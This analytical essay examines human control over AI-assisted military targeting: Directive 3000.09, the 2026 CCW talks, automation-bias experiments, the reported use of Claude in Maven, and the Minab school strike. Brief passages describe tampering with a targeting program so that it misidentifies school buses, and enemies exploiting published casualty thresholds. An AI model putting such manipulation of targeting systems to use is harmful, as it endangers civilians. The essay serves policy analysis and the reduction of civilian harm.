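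The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive them. A weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input.

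The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or define "appropriate". American diplomats say the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise it without controlling the weapon manually, as long as they decide how, when, where and why to use it. The 2023 version was still current in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it while publishing terms of an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress because it is a department policy.

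The officer with 20 seconds probably doesn't breach the directive, because it covers weapons, and his program only recommends targets for him to select. Even if the directive did cover the program, his superiors could say they exercised judgement when they chose the program, its threshold and the district.

Article 36 introduced the phrase **"meaningful human control"** in 2013, and campaigners have used it since. In a 2016 paper the group listed what it requires: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; time for a person to judge and intervene; and accountability. At least two of these are missing in the officer's case. He doesn't know what a score of 91 means or how old the photograph is, and he couldn't find out in 20 seconds. But the phrase sets no minimum time, so an army that wanted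 to keep its pace could claim his control was meaningful.

Until 2026, diplomats in Geneva worked with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked them, among other things, whether a person could exercise this judgement indirectly, before the system selects its target, and which features of the context should determine how much judgement is needed and when.

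Under the formula, 20 seconds may be plenty for a sailor deciding whether to stop a missile at sea, because speed, height and course nearly settle the matter, but far too little for an officer deciding whether to strike a house with a family upstairs. Yet the formula lets each armed force decide what the context demands. If judgement exercised beforehand counts, the officer's superiors can give the same answer as under the American directive.

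So the disagreement is mainly about whose judgement counts, and less about the 20 seconds. Davidovic would say the superiors' earlier choices were too remote from the particular house to justify the attack. Those choices do have some weight, since a commander who spends a week testing a program and confines it to military radars has exercised a good deal of judgement. But nobody exercised any judgement about these four people before the officer opened the file.

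### Whether a reviewer catches the machine's mistakes

People often require human review because they assume the reviewer will notice errors. An army can't test that assumption by counting how often its officers reject targets, because two officers can reject the same number and catch very different numbers of errors. If a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, an officer who rejects 50 at random will remove about five of the wrong ones, and the remaining list will still be about 90 per cent correct. A better officer who also rejects 50 might remove 40 wrong targets, which would leave 60 among the remaining 950 instead of about 95.

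In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied when people defer to a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to use advice because it comes from a machine. They ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could then revise their answers after receiving advice, which some were told came from a human analyst and others from an AI system. The descriptions also varied in how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

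In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People also relied more on an adviser, human or machine, that they believed had been heavily tested. A short familiarisation course might therefore make officers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. That is only an inference, because the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions.

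*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a task closer to targeting in two experiments with simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong.

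When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than chance. They could check the robot only against a fading memory. An officer with a full file might therefore do better, but one with 20 seconds and a photograph would be in much the same position.

Review can also fail when people trust the machine too little, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* reported a descending aircraft while their computer correctly showed it climbing. An army could test its reviewers by adding files it knows to be wrong to their queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. The results would show whether 20 seconds is enough for a given kind of target, which none of the three formulas can show.

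### Human approval in the war on Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on one from the Guardian. In March 2026, the Washington Post reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was being used in Maven, where it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. People still approved the strikes, though the number of targets doesn't show how long they spent on each one.

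The public evidence doesn't show that AI caused the strike on the girls' school in Minab. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officers had reportedly set the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data from when the building was part of a neighbouring naval base. Officials told the newspaper that human error was more likely than a fault in new technology to be the cause. These findings don't establish whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or processed the old data without flagging it.

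If that account is correct, a rule requiring a human decision wouldn't have saved the children, because people did decide. A limit on area or duration wouldn't have saved them either. A requirement to compare every target with a recent image before approving it would have addressed the mistake more directly, but it would have slowed the campaign.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. The company had let the armed forces use Claude on classified networks but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in either use, but it objected to a supplier setting conditions on military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

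On 27 February, the day before the strike on Minab, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in late March, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

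OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon around the same time. The published terms bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract applies those policies as they stood when it signed, which protects the company if the Pentagon later rewrites Directive 3000.09. But the directive permits autonomous weapons after review, so the contract's limit is looser than the one Anthropic wanted.

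Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons prevents a model from ranking a thousand targets for people to approve. Claude's reported use in Maven was compatible with Anthropic's ban because a person gave the final approval. The dispute was therefore about a use the Pentagon said it didn't want, while the use already under way raised the problem of an officer having only 20 seconds to approve a target.

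### What the experts agreed in September

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal that the other 127 support. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years.

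*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's text, called for context-appropriate human judgement and control. It also prohibited attacks on civilians by autonomous weapons, which existing law already forbids, and barred states from acquiring such weapons if they couldn't use them lawfully. The ICRC's broader ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people would also have protected enemy soldiers, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records calls in early 2026 to add such a ban.

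The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair "stopped the clock" to let delegates finish that night, which may be why The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September. The report's working description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the purpose a system was designed for doesn't matter.

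He also explained when the machine, rather than a person, chooses the targets. If an officer picks out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks it, the officer has chosen the group of targets. If the officer names only a class, such as "rocket launchers", and the system decides which ones to attack, the system fits the description. The coalition's farmland drones would fit it. So would the Zaporizhzhia drone if it could search for fuel tanks in general, but not if it could only home in on tanks its operator had already marked.

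The United States and Russia forced negotiators to drop several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation reported in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for removing references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and for narrowing the text to humanitarian law. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

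Removing the words about predictability affects human judgement as well as engineering. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that people have meaningful control over a weapon only if they understand its effects where they use it. It says this depends on the weapon being predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If an officer can't predict what a drone will do, they can't judge what will happen when they authorise it to operate for two hours.

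At a preparatory meeting that month, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the text still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. He called the result "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Despite its criticism, Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

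The wording on human judgement also changed, to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On this narrower reading, the officer who approved the drones for two hours has already exercised the required judgement, and requiring a human decision adds little to the limits on the machine.

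### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening formal negotiations.

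Løvold (2026) traces the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
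| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

By the 2.00 version, supporters of a treaty had already given up any promise of a binding result. Løvold reports that Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Shortly before five that morning, the conference agreed to elaborate an instrument over two years. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, but the parties would have to accept that by consensus.

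The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but allowed that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not produced a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because states had never before agreed in this forum to work on an instrument, but the one they can now spend two years on may not prohibit anything.

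The number of states in favour of binding rules depends on the proposal they were asked about. Anews cites 163 that supported a UN General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument, which is a weaker commitment than backing a binding treaty on a fixed timetable. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Reports conflict on France and Germany. WGCU lists them among the supporters of binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

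American opposition also differed from Russia's. Before the conference, the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. According to Antena 3, diplomats who took part said the Americans had looked for a compromise, while the Russians had obstructed the talks from the first day.

### Why some states oppose new rules

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegation argued that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that nobody had made a convincing case for further preemptive restrictions. It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

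The United States has made the last argument in more detail since at least 2018. A weapon that recognises its target can hit it with a smaller warhead, and a weapon that fails to find its target can disarm itself. These benefits are plausible, and a ban that covered such features could lead to more civilian deaths. But without a reliable human error rate to compare against, the claim that autonomous weapons would cause less harm overall is as hard to test as Arkin's was. It is also no reason to oppose a rule that bans only unpredictable autonomous weapons.

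The duties of distinction and proportionality already bind whoever launches an autonomous weapon, so the argument that existing law is enough is partly right. A new treaty wouldn't make an attack on a petrol station any more unlawful than it is now. But those duties don't set how long a drone may search, what its operator must know, or when a person has to look at the target. Austria told the same meeting that without shared rules, states would develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia wants to leave the forms of control to each state, which would have that result.

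Turkey makes and exports armed drones, and its concerns are partly commercial. It asked for the record to state that nothing in the experts' report limits legitimate research and industry or requires states to share source code or training data. It also opposes using the report as the basis for a binding treaty.

Military planners have another reason to resist any rule that a person must approve each attack, because jamming could stop every drone that obeyed it. Limits on where and when a drone may attack, if set before launch, don't have this weakness, since the drone can carry its own map and clock. Both kinds of rule are hard to verify. A software update may turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector would see no difference in the aircraft. A state that followed the rules might therefore have to fight one that only claimed to follow them.

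Armies could secretly break rules limiting autonomous weapons, but the same is true of much of the law of war, which states have still found useful. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers. But those lasers added little military value beyond what other weapons provided, whereas several armies are already building their plans around autonomous drones.

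Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did in the 1990s when they grew tired of waiting for it to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined the resulting Ottawa Convention, but WGCU notes that it gradually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stocks. A treaty on autonomous weapons might influence countries that don't join in the same way. It might also lose members when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently left the landmine treaty.

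## What is lost and gained when practice becomes explicit rules

Even a well-chosen rule changes the armed force that adopts it. Suppose the coalition replaces its officers' judgement of who is a fighter with a written test applied by software. This makes the test explicit, automates its use and greatly speeds up the work. Critics often blame one of these changes for harm that comes from another. One way to check whether the written test is responsible is to ask whether the harm would still occur if officers applied it themselves, at their old pace.

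### Costs of writing the rule down

An enemy has more reason to study a fixed rule than one officer's habits, because a trick that works against one unit will work against every unit that follows the rule. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) calls for software that recognises red crosses and red crescents, but warns that an unscrupulous force may display these symbols to deter attacks. Trained programs have a similar weakness, even though nobody wrote out their rules. Stewart and Hinds (2023), who advise the ICRC, suggest in *Algorithms of war* that someone could conceivably tamper with a targeting program so that it identifies school buses as enemy vehicles.

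Soldiers' habits, like software's rules, are predictable. People who plant bombs learn by watching patrols that they stop for fresh soil. But engineers can change every copy of the software at once, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. An army can also send some cases to a person at random, so that an enemy who has worked out the software's rules can't rely on them.

Officers may also treat written limits as permissions. A commander may set a limit of six expected deaths to stop officers from exceeding it without approval, but a busy officer may read it as approval for six, as happened with some casualty cut-off values. Something similar may have happened in Afghanistan. In July 2009 the commander of the international force told leaders to limit air strikes on "residential compounds and other locations likely to produce civilian casualties". CNA, the research organisation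 that employs Lewis and Ilachinski, analysed the strikes that followed. Troops took more care over compounds, but several strikes still hit gatherings of people outdoors. The phrase "other locations" covered those gatherings, but troops apparently paid more attention to the order's one concrete example, residential compounds.

This doesn't prove that the order made troops less careful outdoors, because nobody knows what the same troops would have done without it. Commanders then wrote clearer guidance, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm from air strikes fell. An army could check directly whether officers treat six as a target to get under. If they do, unusually many casualty estimates will be five or six, and unusually few will be seven.

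### One error, repeated

Troops in Afghanistan were banned from firing warning shots after a few of the shots harmed civilians. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, the ban removed one of the few ways troops had to warn people and caused a net increase in civilian harm. People applied the ban at a human pace and without software, so a written rule alone can cause the same error to be repeated, unlike the scattered mistakes individuals make.

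Suppose the coalition assesses 10,000 men, all civilians. Of these, 300 are shepherds, who carry rifles and cross the hills at night. In one system, 100 officers assess 100 men each and wrongly mark 5 per cent of them as fighters. Their errors are independent of one another and of the men's occupations. In the other system, a program applies a single rule that marks every shepherd as a fighter and everyone else as a civilian, so its error rate is 3 per cent.

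| | 100 officers | One rule |
|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly marked | 500 on average | 300 |
| Shepherds among them | 15 | 300 |
| Other men among them | 485 | 0 |
| A shepherd's risk | 5% | 100% |
| Another man's risk | 5% | 0% |
| Error rate where a tenth of the men are shepherds | 5% | 10% |
| Men wrongly marked if the majority of three assessments decides | About 73 | 300 |

The rule makes 200 fewer mistakes than the officers, and a man who didn't know his own occupation would sensibly prefer it. But it wrongly marks 285 more shepherds. Its error rate also depends on where the coalition uses it. In a mountain district where a tenth of the men are shepherds, it makes twice as many mistakes as the officers.

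Independent errors can also cancel out. If three officers assess each man and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent, though this takes three times as much work. Running the rule three times would produce the same 300 mistakes.

How soon anyone notices depends on whether somebody investigates. Suppose investigators look into a random one in ten of the marked men and need three weeks to identify each one. Three shepherds in a row would be strong evidence of a pattern, because random errors would produce that only about once in 37,000 times (0.03³). On average, the rule will have assessed 1,000 men by the time it marks the third shepherd they investigate.

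At 50 assessments a day, that takes 20 days, and the finding arrives on day 41. By then the rule has wrongly marked about 62 shepherds, and correcting it protects the other 238. At 1,000 assessments a day, the program finishes all 10,000 men in ten days, before the investigators have completed one case. Writing the rule down causes the error to repeat, and the faster the program runs, the more people the error affects before anyone can correct it.

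The officers' errors contain no such pattern, and even a bad officer is hard to identify. Suppose investigators checked all 100 of each officer's assessments. An officer who was wrong 10 per cent of the time would make about ten mistakes, but about three of the 100 ordinary officers would make ten or more by bad luck.

Real officers aren't fully independent, because they often rely on the same information. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A hundred officers who looked up the school in that database would all have found the same outdated entry.

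### Costs of speed and volume

A force can attack more targets when each one takes less staff time to prepare, but a written rule doesn't by itself increase the number of attacks. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on the same Bloomberg report, says that preparing a list of proposed targets could take staff hours in earlier conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, officers used Maven to do much of that work in minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site.

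Software was only one reason for the hurry. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets. But staff would have found such an order harder to carry out without the software.

Wrongful strikes can increase even when accuracy improves, if the force attacks more often. A force that makes ten strikes a day and gets 10 per cent of them wrong makes one wrongful strike a day. If a program halves the error rate but the force now makes 100 strikes a day, five of them are wrongful. An Israeli intelligence source quoted in Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* said that with Habsora, a system that selects targets for air strikes, the emphasis was "on quantity and not quality".

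The same article quotes Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, who says the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones. That is a fair reply if a smart weapon replaces a dumb one in an attack that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't address attacks that happen only because they have become easy to prepare.

A stronger reply is that quick preparation leaves more time for the final check. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting. Analysts study the "pattern of life" around a target, meaning who is there and when, and they can't observe a week of civilian life in less than a week. Old footage is a poor substitute. Video of Kabul from before August 2021 wouldn't have shown how people behaved once the Taliban had taken over and the evacuation had begun. Delay also gives residents time to take shelter or leave. A commander could use the hours that software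 saves to watch the target, but somebody has to order that. A daily cap on the number of targets each officer may review would protect that time without changing the targeting rule.

### Costs of taking people out of the decision

Some costs arise because people stop making the decisions themselves, and would arise even if the program worked slowly. Officers who only approve a program's choices get less of the practice that trains intuition. The best direct evidence that experts lose skill this way comes from medicine.

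*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

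Software can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with detection software did better in later examinations than those who trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors. Beginners may learn what to look for from the program's markings, while experts may search less hard.

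There is much less evidence about soldiers. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of generative AI on human thinking and decisions "unexplored", although the US Army has tried generative AI in planning for several years. Defense One (2026) cites research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. These findings describe how people behave while they have the tool, so they don't show a lasting loss of skill.

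An army might not notice its officers getting worse at assessing targets without the program, because often nobody checks who a dead man was, whereas a laboratory can test the tissue a doctor removes from the bowel. The army could make officers assess some old cases with known answers without the program. They would need the skill whenever an enemy jammed the system or a supplier withdrew it.

When people decide whether to use force, they can refuse. In 2011, during the uprising against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, the army made clear that it would not fire on protesters. Kenneth Roth, a former director of Human Rights Watch, argues in a column republished by Formosa Deportiva that this ensured Mubarak's fall and that armed robots might have kept him in power. A ruler with robots needs the obedience of only the few people who control the software, rather than thousands of soldiers. Roth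 adds that the experts' report agreed in Geneva covers only war, so it doesn't address a government's use of such weapons against its own people.

Refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however. In August 2013 Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in a single day. Engineers could program a robot never to fire on a crowd, which might be more dependable than hoping that soldiers will refuse. But a ruler who controls the engineers can order them to remove the ban. This would be harder if the power to remove it were split between people who don't answer to the same superior, a stronger version of the two key-holders in Arkin's design. Having fewer people involved also means fewer witnesses. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly because six officers who had worked with it talked to a journalist.

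The last disadvantage is that nobody may deserve the blame for a wrongful death. People usually blame someone only for what they could have foreseen and prevented. After a mistaken strike, a programmer may not have been able to foresee that particular target, the approving officer may have had no time to check it, and the commander may have had good reason to trust them both. Punishing the program would be pointless. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, and Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it makes the use of autonomous weapons unethical.

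The Minab strike shows how blame can be spread across several parties even when people approve the attack. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Zee News, Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command that carried out the strike, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. Officials described a series of preventable lapses rather than a single decisive error.

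States remain responsible when individuals escape blame. Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Individuals can escape blame even when people make every decision themselves, as when the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike of August 2021. An armed force can close part of this gap in accountability by naming a responsible person before the system operates, as Arkin's and Blycha's designs require. But that person will be a scapegoat unless they have time to check the system's work and the authority to stop it.

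### What explicit rules gain

At a checkpoint, a soldier fired a warning flare, but the approaching car didn't stop. The air was hazy, and he judged he had time to fire another flare before he had to shoot. The driver saw the second one and stopped. Lewis and Ilachinski give this as an example of patience, but another soldier in the same haze might have opened fire. A rule requiring a second flare whenever the car is far enough away gives every driver the same chance.

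Such rules can also restrain frightened people. In the first half of 2005, American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties by firing on vehicles or people they thought threatening. Soldiers tended to fire from much farther away than self-defence required. Commanders changed the procedures in the middle of the year, and casualties from such incidents fell significantly, with soldiers still deciding when to fire.

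A program also has no wish for revenge. Roth quotes an Israeli soldier who trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and who added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is one man's testimony, with no comparison of how often angry soldiers and the machine were wrong. Roth replies that angry people can still set the machine's margin of error. A threshold chosen in anger affects every case until somebody changes it, while a grieving officer may misjudge the cases he sees that week. Making killing easier isn't clearly a gain either, because reluctance sometimes makes people check again.

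Written procedures also produce records that people can check. The international force in Afghanistan began counting civilian casualties in late 2008, partly to answer outside accusations, and later used the figures to find out what was going wrong. CNA's analysts used a spreadsheet to track the share of strikes that harmed civilians each month. In January 2011 they saw the share rising for several kinds of operation and alerted headquarters, which quickly changed its procedures, and the rates fell again. These were records of human decisions, and records of software may be less useful. Stewart and Hinds warn that when one program's output feeds another, a small fault can grow at each stage until it is almost impossible to trace.

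An explicit number also lets outsiders challenge the values behind it, as critics did with Israel's reported allowance of 20 civilian deaths. But publishing a number may help an enemy. If the coalition announced that strikes with more than ten expected civilian deaths needed a general's approval, the enemy could house 11 civilians above each rocket store. The enemy would gain only a delay if the general could still approve the strike. Publishing how the coalition recognises fighters, however, would help the enemy hide them. An army could therefore disclose its limits on civilian harm and keep its methods of recognition secret.

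### Earlier warning of civilians

The most hopeful proposal is to use AI to look for civilians. CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The US military in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target, but in about half the cases the target itself turned out to be civilian. A more precise bomb doesn't protect someone whom the crew has mistaken for a fighter. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four kinds of alert:

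- The crew often zooms in just before firing and misses people who walk into the area. Software could keep scanning the surroundings.
- Software could compare the latest image with the one that analysts used to estimate casualties, and point out differences such as extra cars beside a house.
- It could detect that the car a drone is following is no longer the one that analysts identified.
- It could find a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed, perhaps because an infrared camera doesn't show colours clearly.

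They think such tools might have helped before the 2021 Kabul strike. An alert about people near the car could have made the crew pause, and better information about civilian sites could have given an innocent explanation for the driver's stop at an aid organisation.

Lewis and Ilachinski don't estimate how much harm AI would prevent. Their paper says civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20 per cent within a year, but this followed changes to orders and procedures, and the analysts who measured the fall had helped recommend those changes. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm and says AI could at least partially mitigate all of them, which could mean preventing most of the harm or very little. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) also says AI has great potential, provided the software supplements human analysts rather than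 replacing them.

Alerts have a clear advantage over target recommendations because a false alarm usually causes only a delay. Suppose civilians enter the area in 20 of 1,000 planned strikes. The software detects them in 18 cases and raises a false alarm in 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980. Crews would pause 67 times, and about one pause in four would be justified. An alert with that accuracy could be well worth having, although the same accuracy would be indefensible in a list of people to kill.

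In the two strikes where the software missed the civilians, those civilians might be in more danger than before if the crew took the lack of an alert to mean the area was clear. Staff seem to have made a similar mistake at Minab when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule the target out. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski had seen no armed forces seeking new equipment because it would protect civilians, and Palantir added this feature only after the strike on the school.
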